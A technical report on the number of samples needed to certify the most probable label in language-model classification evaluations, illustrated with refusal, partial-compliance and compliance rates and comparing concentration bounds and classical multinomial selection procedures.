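# How many samples it takes to certify the most probable label in a classification evaluation

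## What it means to certify the most probable label

A classification evaluation sorts a language model's outputs into a small set of labels and reports how often each label came up. In a safety evaluation, a judge (a person or a second model) might read each answer to a harmful or doubtful request and mark it as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Evaluators often report only the label with the highest count. But a language model normally picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can draw a refusal on one run and a full answer on the next, and the most common label in a small batch of runs may not be the one the model gives most often overall. Statisticians call the most probable value of a distribution its mode, and the task of finding it mode estimation. The practical question is how many outputs an evaluator needs to identify the mode reliably.

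Suppose a model receives a request on the border of what it should answer. Over a very long series of runs, it would refuse in 50% of runs, partly comply in 30% and comply in 20%. These long-run shares are the *label probabilities*, written from largest to smallest as p1 = 0.5, p2 = 0.3 and p3 = 0.2. In general, there are K of them. Refuse is the *most probable label*. The *margin*, Δ, is the gap between the two largest probabilities, here 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2.

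An evaluator does not see those probabilities, only n *samples*, meaning labelled observations, and a count for each label. Suppose ten runs give four refusals, five partial answers and one full answer. The *observed winner* is then partly comply, although the most probable label is still refuse. With these probabilities, another label beats refuse in about 23% of batches of ten. Refuse finishes alone in first place in about 66% and ties for first in the other 11%. In learning theory, *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) makes the same distinction, defining a plurality label by the votes it receives and a most probable label by its probability.

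A *certificate* is a statement that the observed winner is the most probable label, made by a procedure that is wrong with probability at most α, the *error allowance* (for example, 0.05). The error allowance caps how often the procedure would name a wrong label if the evaluator repeated the whole exercise. It is not the probability that a particular certificate is wrong, because the label named there either is or is not the most probable one. The cap must hold whatever the label probabilities are, since the evaluator does not know them. *Sequential Mode Estimation with Oracle Queries* (Shah, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) likewise requires the estimator to find the mode, or most probable label, with probability at least 1 − δ for every distribution on the given labels, where δ is the error allowance.

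Being right with probability at least 1 − α is a stronger guarantee than being wrong with probability at most α when a procedure may *abstain*, that is, name no winner because the data do not settle it. Shah and colleagues can require the stronger guarantee because their procedure has no limit on the number of samples. Jain, Nair and colleagues (2021) do the same in *PAC Mode Estimation using PPR Martingale Confidence Sequences*, and they point out that no number of samples fixed in advance is sufficient when the leading probability may be arbitrarily close to its rival's. An evaluator limited to fifty runs therefore cannot guarantee being right 95% of the time on every prompt, but can guarantee being wrong at most 5% of the time if the procedure may abstain. A procedure that always abstains also meets this guarantee but is useless, so the evaluator needs to know how many samples a valid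 procedure takes to usually name a winner.

Jain and colleagues observe that no rule can improve on naming the most frequent label in the sample across all possible distributions. That leaves the harder decision of whether the evidence is strong enough yet to name it.

The word "certificate" in this sense comes from work on reasoning models. *Certified Self-Consistency* (Cordero-Encinar and Duncan, 2025) studies the practice of running a model many times on one question and returning its most common answer. It defines a statistical certificate as an upper bound on the probability that this answer differs from the mode, the model's most probable answer. The paper also gives a reason to care about the mode, which is that it is the best single guess at what the model will output if all wrong guesses are equally bad. In the running example, the best guess for the next run is "refuse", which will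 be wrong half the time.

### Many runs of one prompt, or many prompts

Samples can come from two different designs whose results look alike on paper. An evaluator can fix one prompt and run the model on it n times. The label probabilities then belong to that prompt, and the evaluator certifies the label the model gives most often for it. Alternatively, the evaluator can draw n test items at random from a population of prompts and run each once. In that case the label probabilities are shares across the population, and the certified label is the most common one across items.

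Two imaginary populations show how much the answers can differ. In one, every prompt behaves like the running example, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. In the other, the model always gives the same response to a given prompt: it refuses 50% of the prompts, partly complies with 30% and complies with 20%. An evaluator who runs each item once gets statistically identical data from both populations and can certify refuse in both. But single runs on fresh items, however many there are, cannot reveal that the model always complies with a fifth of the prompts in the second population.

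Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, has names for the two sources of variation. Prediction noise comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, and data noise comes from the choice of questions. By the law of total variance the two add up:

total variance = variance across questions of the expected score + average variance of the score within a question.

If a refusal scores 1 and anything else scores 0, the total variance is 0.25 in both imaginary populations. It is all prediction noise in the population of identical prompts and all data noise in the other. Wang's advice on which noise to count depends on what the evaluator wants to know. An evaluator who cares only about a particular set of questions needs to deal with prediction noise alone, but one who uses the questions to measure a wider ability must also allow for data noise. Extra runs on the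 same questions do not reduce data noise, because a thousand runs of one prompt give a thousand samples of that prompt's behaviour but only one sample from the population of prompts.

Real refusal data show the same gap. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) ran four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful prompts, twenty times each, and had a judge model label every response as refuse, partial or comply. For Llama 3.1 8B, the labels over all prompts were 83.1% refuse, 10.9% partial and 5.9% comply, so refuse was by far the most common label across items. The split on a single prompt could be quite different. Twenty runs of one request for copyrighted content gave 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full ones. A request for a copyrighted passage split 10, 7 and 3, which is close to the running example.

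Larsen also asked how many runs a prompt needs. Larsen drew n of the twenty runs and checked whether their most common label matched the most common label of all twenty, which Larsen treats as ground truth. A single run agreed 92.5% of the time and ten runs 97.8%. These numbers are useful, but they don't certify the most probable label, because they measure agreement with a label chosen from only twenty samples. That label could itself be wrong for a prompt that split 10, 7 and 3, and at n = 20 the agreement is perfect because both labels come from the same runs. The numbers are also averages over prompts, and 68% of the prompts got the same label on all twenty runs. For a prompt like the running example, a single run matches the most probable label half the time.

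Software can make it unclear what n counts. In this report, a sample is always one labelled observation, but Inspect, the evaluation framework of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), uses "sample" for a test item and "epoch" for a repeated run of it. According to UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics*, Inspect's frequency metric treats every scored run of every item as an observation. Fifty items with twenty runs each therefore give a thousand observations, although the evaluator drew only fifty items from the population. Inspect can also reduce each item's runs to their most common score before it computes a metric such as accuracy. This mixes the two designs, because each item then contributes its most common observed label, which may differ from its most probable one. With five runs of the example prompt, refuse is the sole most common label only half the time, and there is a tie for first in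 another 22.5% of cases.

### Neighbouring questions

Certifying the most probable label is a narrower task than estimating the label probabilities. Estimating the 0.5 probability of refuse to within two percentage points at 95% confidence takes about 2,400 runs by the usual normal approximation. Establishing that refuse is more probable than partly comply takes far fewer, because the two are twenty points apart and rough estimates are enough. Certifying the top label can also take more runs than estimating the probabilities. If the probabilities were 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21, estimates accurate to two points would describe the model's behaviour well enough for most purposes but would not establish which label is most probable.

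A label can be the most probable without having an absolute majority (a probability above one half). If three labels have probabilities of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, the first wins by plurality with a margin of 0.05, even though 60% of outputs carry another label. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan, like much of the work on repeated sampling, call a plurality count a "majority vote", which obscures the distinction. Their own stopping rule doesn't require a majority, and they remark that testing whether the leader exceeds one half would be "unnecessarily strong" for identifying the mode.

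Inspect has separate options for a plurality and a majority. In UK AISI's *Multiple Scorers*, the "mode" setting returns the most frequent score, while "majority" requires more than half of the scores to agree. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.scorer* gives "majority" as the default for panels of judge models, so an output stays unscored unless more than half of the judges agree on a grade. Under the previous default, the most common grade won, and the order in which the evaluator had listed the judges broke any tie.

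Over repeated runs, the majority rule can fail to settle a case that plurality settles easily. In the running example, "refuse" has a probability of exactly 0.5, and a majority requires more than that. However many runs the evaluator collects, refusals will exceed half of them only about half the time, while the lead of "refuse" over "partly comply" will keep getting clearer.

A label with an absolute majority of the probability remains the most probable however an evaluator merges the other labels, but a label with only a plurality may not. Larsen tried two ways of reducing the three labels to two, counting partial answers either as compliance or as refusal. If the probabilities are 0.4 for refuse, 0.35 for partly comply and 0.25 for comply, counting partial answers as compliance puts comply ahead by 60% to 40%, and counting them as refusal puts refuse ahead by 75% to 25%. In the running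 example, the stricter mapping produces an exact tie. The most probable label therefore depends on both the model and the list of labels, so an evaluator has to fix the list before looking at the counts.

The most probable label is not necessarily correct. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan report how often the most common answer was right on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. For the small model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, before any further training, the most common answer was right on 36.0% of problems with ten runs each and on 36.6% with a hundred. The extra runs gave better evidence of which answer the model favours but hardly changed how often that answer was right. Many of these problems never reached a certificate within the hundred runs, so the figures are not an error rate for certified answers. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* proves a weak link between being most probable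 and being correct. If only one label is correct and the most probable label is wrong, at least half of all outputs must be wrong; with two correct labels, at least a third must be. In an evaluation of refusals, "correct" can mean that the judge read the output properly or that the model behaved as it should, and a certificate guarantees neither.

### Working assumptions

The calculations that follow rest on three assumptions, which hold until later sections question them.

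Samples are assumed to be independent, meaning that the label of one run does not change the odds for the next. For a fixed prompt, Cordero-Encinar and Duncan make this assumption and argue that ordinary random decoding satisfies it, since the model generates each answer afresh. In the design with many items, independence requires the evaluator to draw the items separately and at random from the population.

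Certification assumes that the label probabilities stay fixed while the evaluator samples. This requires one version of the model, one prompt (or one population of prompts), one temperature (the setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is) and one judge with one set of instructions. Larsen's twenty runs per prompt do not meet this condition because they span four temperatures. Agreement between a single run and the most common label fell from 98.7% at temperature 0 to 90.3% at temperature 1.0, so a split of 10, 7 and 3 over the pooled runs reflects a mixture of four distributions. The most probable label in that mixture may differ from the most probable label at the temperature users will get.

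Certifying the most probable label requires that there be only one, so the highest label probability, p1, must be strictly larger than the second highest, p2. Shah and colleagues first define the mode as any label that shares the top probability, then assume a strict gap for their analysis. With probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, there is no single label to certify, however many samples are drawn. Exact ties are probably rare in real models, but near-ties are a more practical worry because the number of samples needed grows without limit as the margin between p1 and p2 shrinks towards zero.

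## How the margin sets the number of samples

The number of samples needed rises quickly as the margin shrinks. To calculate how quickly, we assume that the evaluator already knows the label probabilities, which Cordero-Encinar and Duncan call the oracle setting. This assumption is unrealistic, but it separates the samples needed because the margin is small from the extra samples needed because the margin is unknown, which the next section covers. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan count an error whenever the most probable label ties for first or finishes lower.

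### Comparing the top label with one rival at a time

In the running example, a model refuses with probability 0.5, partly complies with probability 0.3 and fully complies with probability 0.2. To compare "refuse" with "partly comply", we can score each sample +1 for a refusal, −1 for a partial answer and 0 for full compliance. The sum of the scores is the number of refusals minus the number of partial answers, so "refuse" leads exactly when the sum is positive. The expected score of one sample is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, so the expected lead after 100 samples is 20. "Partly comply" ties or overtakes "refuse" only if the average score is at least 0.2 below its expected value.

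Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of such a shortfall. Take n independent scores that all lie in an interval of width w. The probability that their average falls t or more below its expected value is at most exp(−2nt²/w²), where exp(x) means e to the power x. Scores between −1 and +1 have w = 2, and the shortfall that matters for a rival label j is t = p1 − pj. Hence

P(rival j ties with or beats the top label) ≤ exp(−n(p1 − pj)²/2).

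After 100 samples the bound is exp(−2), or 13.5%, for partly comply and exp(−4.5), or 1.1%, for comply.

The top label fails to win if at least one rival catches up. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events occurs is no more than the sum of their probabilities. There are K − 1 rivals, and none is closer to the top label than the margin Δ, so

P(error) ≤ (K − 1) exp(−nΔ²/2).

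Requiring the right-hand side to be at most the error allowance α and solving for n gives

n ≥ (2/Δ²) ln((K − 1)/α),

where ln is the natural logarithm. In the running example K = 3, Δ = 0.2 and α = 0.05, so n must be at least 50 × ln 40 = 184.4, which rounds up to 185 samples. The table gives the same calculation for other margins and for longer lists of labels, all at α = 0.05.

| Margin Δ | K = 3 | K = 10 | K = 100 |
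|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 47 | 65 | 95 |
| 0.2 | 185 | 260 | 380 |
| 0.1 | 738 | 1,039 | 1,519 |
| 0.05 | 2,952 | 4,155 | 6,073 |
| 0.02 | 18,445 | 25,965 | 37,955 |
| 0.01 | 73,778 | 103,860 | 151,818 |

Halving the margin Δ quadruples the number of samples needed. After n samples, the top label's expected lead is nΔ, while the random variation in that lead grows only in proportion to √n. The lead is clearly larger than the variation once nΔ is a few times √n, which happens when n is a few times 1/Δ².

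The number of labels matters much less than the margin because it enters only through a logarithm. At a margin of 0.1, going from 3 labels to 100, about 33 times as many, only about doubles the required samples, from 738 to 1,519. The error allowance α also enters through a logarithm, so tightening it adds relatively few samples. With three labels at the same margin, cutting α from 5% to 1% raises the requirement from 738 to 1,060.

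Using each rival's own gap in the union bound often avoids even the modest growth with K, whereas the formula treats every rival as if it were as close as the runner-up. Suppose an evaluation has 100 labels, where the first has probability 0.5, the second has 0.4, and the other 98 share the remaining 0.1 equally. The 98 minor labels add almost nothing to the sum, so 600 samples are enough instead of 1,519. In the running example, using the separate gaps of 0.2 and 0.3 lowers the count from 185 to 151.

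Evaluators usually collect far fewer runs than this for a single prompt. In twenty runs, one of Larsen's prompts produced three labels 10, 7 and 3 times. If those shares were the true probabilities, the margin would be 0.15 and the basic formula would require 328 runs.

### How much of the count is slack

Hoeffding's inequality is easy to use because it needs only the range of the scores, but that also makes it conservative. In the running example, the true chance of an error after 185 samples is about 0.1%, far below the 5% that the evaluator was willing to accept. For very small n, the bound is uninformative because it exceeds 1. With ten samples it is 2 × exp(−0.2) = 1.64, while the true chance that "refuse" is not the single most common label in the sample is about 34%.

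Part of the slack comes from samples that score 0. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the possibility that every score is +1 or −1, yet a fifth of the samples in the running example are full compliance and don't change the difference between refusals and partial answers. Bernstein's inequality takes this into account through the variance of a score,

σ² = p1 + pj − (p1 − pj)²,

which is 0.76 for refuse against partly comply. With d = p1 − pj, the version in Cordero-Encinar and Duncan bounds the chance that rival j catches up by

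exp(−nd² / (2σ² + (2/3)d + (2/3)d²)).

Summed over both rivals, this gives 127 samples. When two labels take all the probability, Bernstein's inequality does slightly worse than Hoeffding's, because there are no zeros to lower the variance and its denominator has extra terms. With probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, Bernstein's needs 616 samples and Hoeffding's needs 600.

The Chernoff bound uses the whole distribution of the score. Let S be the sum of the n scores and λ any negative number. Then S is zero or less exactly when exp(λS) is at least 1. By Markov's inequality, the probability that a positive quantity reaches 1 is no more than its expected value. Because the samples are independent, the expected value of exp(λS) is the nth power of

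M(λ) = p1 exp(λ) + pj exp(−λ) + (1 − p1 − pj).

Any negative λ gives a valid bound, so one can choose the λ that makes M smallest. Setting the derivative to zero gives exp(λ) = √(pj/p1), at which point M equals 1 − (√p1 − √pj)². The result is

P(rival j ties with or beats the top label) ≤ exp(−nI), with I = −ln(1 − (√p1 − √pj)²).

For "refuse" against "partly comply", M is 0.9746 and I is 0.0257. For "refuse" against "comply", I is 0.0699. The two terms first sum to less than 5% at n = 117, where "partly comply" contributes 4.93% and "comply" 0.03%. Nearly all of the risk comes from the runner-up, so the margin between the top two labels summarizes the problem well.

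No method can improve the exponent I for the runner-up. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan use Sanov's theorem, a result about large samples, to prove that the true error probability shrinks at exactly this exponential rate. An error requires the observed shares to move from the true probabilities to a tie or past it, and the tied distribution that is easiest to reach by chance determines the rate. In the running example, that distribution has refuse and partly comply at 39.7% each and comply at 20.5%. Its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution (a measure of distance that governs how improbable it is for samples from one distribution to resemble another) is again 0.0257. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) relies on both the bound and the exactness of its exponent in its analysis of voting.

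The Chernoff bound has the exact exponent, but the number of samples it gives can still be reduced. The true probability is roughly exp(−nI) multiplied by a factor that shrinks like 1/√n, which the bound omits. A refinement due to Bahadur and Ranga Rao, which Cordero-Encinar and Duncan work out for this problem, includes this factor. For the running example at n = 117, the factor is about 0.18, which reduces the bound's 4.9% to about 0.9%.

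### Exact sums and the normal approximation

If the probabilities are known, there is no need for a bound. The exact error probability is a sum over all possible counts. Each set of counts x1, x2, …, xK that adds up to n has the multinomial probability

(n! / (x1! x2! … xK!)) × p1^x1 × p2^x2 × … × pK^xK,

and the error is the total for all sets in which the top label's count does not exceed every other count. With three runs of the running example, refuse finishes alone in first place if it comes up three times (probability 0.125) or twice (0.375). In every other case it ties or loses, so the exact error is 0.5.

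Cordero-Encinar and Duncan recommend this calculation for batches of up to about fifty samples and give an algorithm for it. The algorithm adds the rivals one at a time and tracks the top label's count, the highest rival count so far and the number of samples already allotted. Its running time grows as Kn³, so they regard large n as intractable. This is mainly a problem when there are many possible answers. An evaluation with three labels has only 17,391 possible sets of counts at n = 185, and a computer can add up their probabilities directly in a moment.

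For larger problems the normal approximation is quick and usually close. By the central limit theorem, the lead of the top label over rival j approximately follows a normal distribution with mean n(p1 − pj) and variance nσ². The chance that the rival catches up is then about

Φ(−(p1 − pj)√n / σ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most x. Summed over both rivals, this gives 54 samples for the running example. That figure is about right if a coin toss settles ties. To count every tie as an error, one subtracts half a vote from the expected lead (a continuity correction, because leads are whole numbers), and the requirement rises to about 58. The exact error probability at 58 samples is also about 5%.

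The table compares the methods at α = 0.05 for two sets of probabilities. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan used the second set, which has a margin of 0.03, to compare the bounds with exact and simulated error rates.

| Method | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.38, 0.35, 0.27 | Guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, smallest gap used for every rival | 185 | 8,198 | Yes |
| Hoeffding, each rival's own gap | 151 | 6,658 | Yes |
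| Bernstein, summed over rivals | 127 | 4,923 | Yes |
| Chernoff, summed over rivals | 117 | 4,857 | Yes |
| Normal approximation, ties as errors | about 58 | about 2,225 | No |

The choice of method changes the number of samples by a factor of three or four in both columns. Reducing the margin from 0.2 to 0.03 increases it by a factor of about forty with any of the methods. An evaluator who uses the crudest formula will therefore take more samples than necessary, but can still tell which prompts need the most samples.

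For small margins, the Chernoff bound gives a sample count about 2.2 times that of the normal approximation at α = 0.05. The ratio falls as α decreases, to about 1.4 at α = 0.001, because the exponential part of the error then dominates the factor that the Chernoff bound leaves out.

*Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) shows the same slack in the simplest case, a choice between two answers. For a model that gives the correct answer 60% of the time, the paper uses the binomial distribution to calculate that a vote needs 40 samples to be right 90% of the time. Hoeffding's inequality gives 116 and the Chernoff bound 113. No sample scores 0 when there are only two answers, so using the full distribution of the score, as the Chernoff bound does, saves almost nothing. Nearly all of the gap between these bounds and 40 comes from the 1/√n factor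 they omit.

The last column of the table matters for a certificate because the normal formula is an approximation and can understate the error. For refuse against partly comply, its exponent is Δ²/(2σ²) = 0.0263, slightly more than the exact 0.0257, so the formula's error is too low for very large n. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan write a simplified version of the formula as an inequality, but it would be safer to treat it as an approximation for small margins, where the two exponents agree closely. For 0.38 against 0.35, both are 0.00062.

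The Berry–Esseen theorem can turn the approximation into a guarantee by bounding its error, but the guarantee requires many samples. The theorem uses the average absolute cube of a score's deviation from its mean. The paper's correction uses the signed cube instead, which is negative for 0.38 against 0.35. The corrected curve is therefore a good estimate, very close to the exact values in the paper's comparison, but not a proven bound. With the absolute cube and the paper's constant of 0.56, a guarantee for the running example would take more than 760 samples, four times as many as Hoeffding's inequality requires. When there are only a few labels, the exact sum gives a tighter and safer result.

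### Equal margins can need different numbers of samples

The basic formula depends on the probabilities only through the margin, but the sharper bounds show that two pairs of labels with the same margin can need very different numbers of samples. For a top label and a single rival at α = 0.05, the Chernoff bound requires 597 samples if the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, but 111 if they are 0.15 and 0.05. Hoeffding's inequality gives 600 in both cases.

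The difference comes from the samples that carry either of the two labels, since the others don't affect their order. In the first pair every sample counts, but the leader gets only 55% of them. In the second pair only one sample in five counts, but the leader gets 75% of those, which is a much clearer lead. More generally, a share p1 + p2 of the samples is relevant, and among these the leader is ahead by Δ/(p1 + p2). By the square rule, the number of relevant samples needed is proportional to (p1 + p2)²/Δ². Dividing by the share of samples that are relevant gives a total proportional to

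(p1 + p2)/Δ².

This matches the variance in the Bernstein and normal formulas, since σ² is p1 + p2 minus a term in Δ² that is negligible when the margin is small. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan call Δ²/σ² the signal-to-noise ratio of the margin and show that it determines the rate at which voting becomes reliable when margins are small. In their experiments on MATH-500, harder mathematics problems tended to have lower ratios. If prompts in a safety evaluation behave similarly, a minority of difficult prompts will need most of the samples.

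Comparing 597 with 111 overstates the saving. A top label with probability 0.15 and a runner-up with 0.05 leave 0.80 for the other labels. Each of those can have at most 0.05, so there must be at least 16. With 17 rivals at 0.05 each, summing over all rivals raises the Chernoff requirement from 111 to 215, which is still far below the 1,166 the basic formula gives for 18 labels.

In an evaluation with three labels, p1 + p2 has only a slight effect on the number of samples needed. The least probable label can't have more than a third of the probability, so p1 + p2 lies between two thirds and one. Near a tie, the numbers of samples needed for two prompts with the same margin can therefore differ by a factor of at most about 1.5. An evaluator who sorts outputs into refuse, partly comply and comply can estimate the number of samples from the margin alone with little loss of accuracy. p1 + p2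 becomes important when an evaluation has many labels and the model spreads its outputs among them.

### Why a near-tie is expensive for every method

Better inequalities reduce the constant in front of 1/Δ², but Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) show in *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* that the number of samples voting needs must still grow as 1/Δ². They consider two labels with probabilities (1 + Δ)/2 and (1 − Δ)/2, and a sample size n of at most 1/Δ². The expected lead, nΔ, is then at most √n, and its standard deviation is about √n. The less probable label therefore wins if the lead falls more than about one standard deviation below its expected value, which has a probability of about 16% at n = 1/Δ² under a normal approximation. The proof allows generously for the error in this approximation and still gives a failure probability of at least 1%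 for very small margins.

With a margin of 0.01, for example, 10,000 samples give an expected lead of 100 votes with a standard deviation of about 100, so the observed winner is wrong roughly one time in six.

The theorem covers only voting, but no other rule can do better for a fixed number of samples, as a symmetrical version of the problem shows. Suppose an evaluator knows that one label has probability 0.505 and the other 0.495, but not which is which. The data are more probable if the label with the higher count is the one with probability 0.505. Naming that label therefore gives the lowest possible error averaged over the two cases, and any other rule must do at least as badly as voting in at least one of them.

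Choosing when to stop as the data arrive doesn't remove the square either. Compare the true distribution with a copy in which the two leading labels have swapped probabilities. A valid rule has to give different answers for the two, and it can do so only by collecting samples that are more probable under one than under the other. The usual measure of this evidence is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. Under the true distribution one sample adds, on average,

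(p1 − p2) ln(p1/p2).

When the labels are nearly tied, ln(p1/p2) is roughly proportional to Δ, so the evidence per sample is roughly proportional to Δ². A rule that names the right label with probability at least 0.95 in both cases needs expected total evidence of at least 0.9 × ln 19 = 2.65. Each sample in the running example supplies 0.102, so any such rule must take at least about 26 samples on average. If the probabilities are 0.41, 0.39 and 0.20, each sample supplies 0.001 and the minimum is about 2,650. Shah and colleagues prove a lower bound on the expected number of samples for any number of labels, and Jain and colleagues note that one of the stopping rules from that work comes within a logarithmic factor of this bound.

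In their main result, Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n, in which a second model scores every answer and the system returns the one with the highest score, needs only about 1/Δ samples. At a margin of 0.01 that is hundreds of samples, where voting needs tens of thousands. But best-of-n solves the different problem of finding a correct answer with a scorer that rates it above all others, so the correct answer has to appear only once. To find the most probable label in the same way, an evaluator would need a scorer that ranks that label first. Huang and colleagues point out that the label probabilities themselves would serve as such a score, but an evaluator who had them would already know which label is most probable.

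### A published bound that leaves out the number of labels

Huang and colleagues also give an upper bound for voting. In the notation used here, they state that

n ≥ (2/Δ²) ln(1/α)

samples are enough for voting to succeed with probability at least 1 − α. This is the basic formula without the factor K − 1. For two labels the formulas coincide, but for three labels and a margin of 0.1 the published version asks for 600 samples instead of 738, and the difference grows with the number of labels.

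The proof doesn't support this saving because it relies on a false claim about the total distance between the observed shares and the true probabilities, which is the sum of the absolute differences over all labels. The claim is that this distance has probability at most α of reaching √(2 ln(1/α)/n), however many labels there are. For one sample from three equally probable labels, the observed shares are 1, 0 and 0 in some order, so the distance is always 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 4/3. But with n = 1 and α = 0.5, the claim implies that the distance reaches 1.18 at most half the time.

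Such a claim must account for the number of labels. Qian, Fruit and colleagues (2020), in *Concentration Inequalities for Multinoulli Random Variables*, find that the total distance between observed shares and true probabilities grows with the square root of the number of labels. A repaired proof along the same lines would have to bring that distance below Δ, which would take a number of samples proportional to K/Δ². Comparing the top label with one rival at a time takes far fewer samples because it ignores errors in the shares that don't affect which label is ahead. The number of samples then grows with the number of labels only as ln(K − 1).

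The bound may still hold even though its proof fails, because the counterexample concerns the distance, not the outcome of a vote. In the running example, the formula without K gives 150 samples, which is enough, since the Chernoff bound guarantees the same result with 117. But one set of probabilities doesn't establish the formula for all of them. An evaluator who needs a guarantee should keep the factor K − 1, which adds about 23% to the number of samples for three labels and α = 0.05.

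## Choosing a sample size before the margin is known

The formulas give the number of samples for a known margin, but an evaluator can learn the margin only by sampling. Planning for the smallest possible margin doesn't help, because the margin can be arbitrarily close to zero and no fixed number of samples is enough for every case.

Ranking and selection, the branch of statistics for picking the best of several options from noisy data, has a standard way around this problem. Before the test, the experimenter chooses the smallest lead worth detecting, then takes enough samples to find the top label reliably whenever the true lead is at least that large. If the true lead is smaller, the procedure still returns a label, but without any guarantee. Statisticians call the sets of probabilities with too small a lead the *indifference zone*, because the experimenter has declared that the choice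 between such close labels doesn't matter, and call the rest the *preference zone*. Eckman and Henderson (2018), in *Fixed-Confidence, Fixed-Tolerance Guarantees for Selection-of-the-Best Procedures*, trace the idea to a 1954 paper by Bechhofer and say it has dominated the design of selection procedures ever since.

### The 1959 procedure

Bechhofer, Elmaghraby and Morse (1959), in *A Single-Sample Multiple-Decision Procedure for Selecting the Multinomial Event*, applied the idea to the most probable label. Their experimenter chooses two numbers in advance. One is a ratio θ*, greater than 1, which is the smallest ratio of p1 to p2 worth detecting. The other is P*, the required probability of naming the right label, which corresponds to 1 − α. The procedure must satisfy

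P(correct selection) ≥ P* whenever p1/p2 ≥ θ*.

Övütmen (2007), in *The Multinomial Selection Problem*, illustrates the choice of θ* with a survey about soft drinks. If the true shares are 0.49, 0.48 and 0.03, a market researcher may not care which of the first two drinks is selected. If they are 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, one drink is clearly the most popular and the researcher should want the survey to identify it. Setting θ* = 2 puts the second case in the preference zone and the first in the indifference zone.

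The procedure is to take n samples in one batch, name the label with the highest count and break any tie at random. Choosing n is harder, because the requirement covers infinitely many sets of probabilities. The experimenter needs to find the set that makes a correct selection least likely, since an n that is large enough for that set is large enough for every set in the preference zone. Ramey and Alam (1978), in *A Bayes Sequential Procedure for Selecting the Most Probable Multinomial Event*, describe the search for this *least favourable* case as the central theme of the classical papers on the problem.

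### The least favourable case

For the 1959 procedure, the least favourable case is the one in which all the rivals are equally probable and the top label is exactly θ* times as probable as each of them:

p1 = θ*/(θ* + K − 1), and every other label has probability 1/(θ* + K − 1).

In *Comparing Systems* (2020), Goldsman credits Kesten and Morse with proving that no other set of probabilities with p1/p2 ≥ θ* gives the procedure a lower chance of naming the right label. They published the result alongside the original paper in 1959.

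An example with three labels and θ* = 2 shows why the result is plausible. No rival may have more than half the probability of the top label. If one rival has all the remaining probability, the split is 0.667, 0.333 and 0, with a margin of 0.333. If both rivals have half the top label's probability, the split is 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The margin is then 0.25, the smallest that the ratio allows, and either rival could overtake the top label by chance.

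With the probabilities fixed at 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the experimenter can calculate the chance of a correct selection for increasing n and stop when it reaches P*. The chance is 50% with one or two samples and 56% with three. According to the tables that Övütmen reproduces, the procedure needs 12 samples for P* = 0.75, 29 for 0.90, 42 for 0.95 and 75 for 0.99. Bechhofer, Elmaghraby and Morse used an exact calculation for small samples and an approximation for large ones.

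The next table gives more of these sample sizes for P* = 0.95, with the margin each ratio implies in the least favourable case for three labels.

| Ratio θ* | Margin at K = 3 | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 5 | K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.400 | 9 | 17 | 29 | 64 |
| 2.0 | 0.250 | 23 | 42 | 81 | 186 |
| 1.6 | 0.167 | 49 | 94 | 185 | 440 |
| 1.4 | 0.118 | 97 | 186 | 374 | 903 |
| 1.2 | 0.063 | 327 | 645 | 1,331 | 3,269 |

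The number of samples again grows roughly as the inverse square of the margin. For three labels, going from θ* = 2 to θ* = 1.2 cuts the margin to a quarter and multiplies the number of samples by about fifteen. These sample sizes are calculated directly from the distribution of the counts, so they are much smaller than those from Hoeffding's inequality. At a margin of 0.25, the direct calculation gives 42 samples and Hoeffding's inequality gives 119. Breaking ties at random also saves a few samples compared with the earlier calculations, which counted every tie as an error.

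Evaluators should check the numbers they copy from such tables. For K = 3, θ* = 1.2 and P* = 0.90, Goldsman lists 437 samples and Övütmen lists 427. In Övütmen's simulation with 427 samples, the right label was selected 89.7% of the time. Either 427 is slightly too few or the gap from 90% is simulation noise, so 437 is the safer number.

In the running example, refuse has probability 0.5 and partly comply 0.3, a ratio of 1.67. A plan based on θ* = 2 therefore gives no guarantee for this prompt, although by the normal approximation refuse would still be the most common label in 42 samples about 93% of the time. To extend the guarantee to this prompt, the evaluator could choose θ* = 1.6 and take 94 samples.

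An evaluator with a fixed budget can also use the table to find how far ahead the most probable label must be for that number of runs to suffice. Larsen, for example, ran each prompt twenty times. With three labels, twenty independent runs guarantee a 95% chance that the most frequent label is the most probable one only if that label is at least about 2.8 times as probable as the next, as with a split of 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21.

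### Ratio or difference

The number of samples in the table grows almost in proportion to the number of labels. This seems to conflict with the earlier result that it grows only with the logarithm of K, but that result assumed a fixed margin. With a fixed ratio, adding labels makes the margin smaller. In the least favourable case, p1 + p2 is (θ* + 1)/(θ* + K − 1) and Δ is (θ* − 1)/(θ* + K − 1), so the earlier rule that n is proportional to (p1 + p2)/Δ² becomes

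n proportional to (θ* + 1)(θ* + K − 1)/(θ* − 1)².

Going from three labels to ten at θ* = 2 multiplies this expression by 2.75. The increase in the table is larger, a factor of 4.4, because there are nine rival labels instead of two.

With three labels, a ratio of exactly 2 always means a margin between 0.25 and 0.333. With 99 labels, the top label could have probability 0.02 and each of the others 0.01, which gives the same ratio but a margin of only 0.01. Whether such a lead is worth detecting depends on the purpose of the evaluation. A researcher studying which of many wordings a model favours may care that one is twice as common as any other, but an evaluator who wants to describe the model's behaviour probably won't care about a difference of one output in a hundred.

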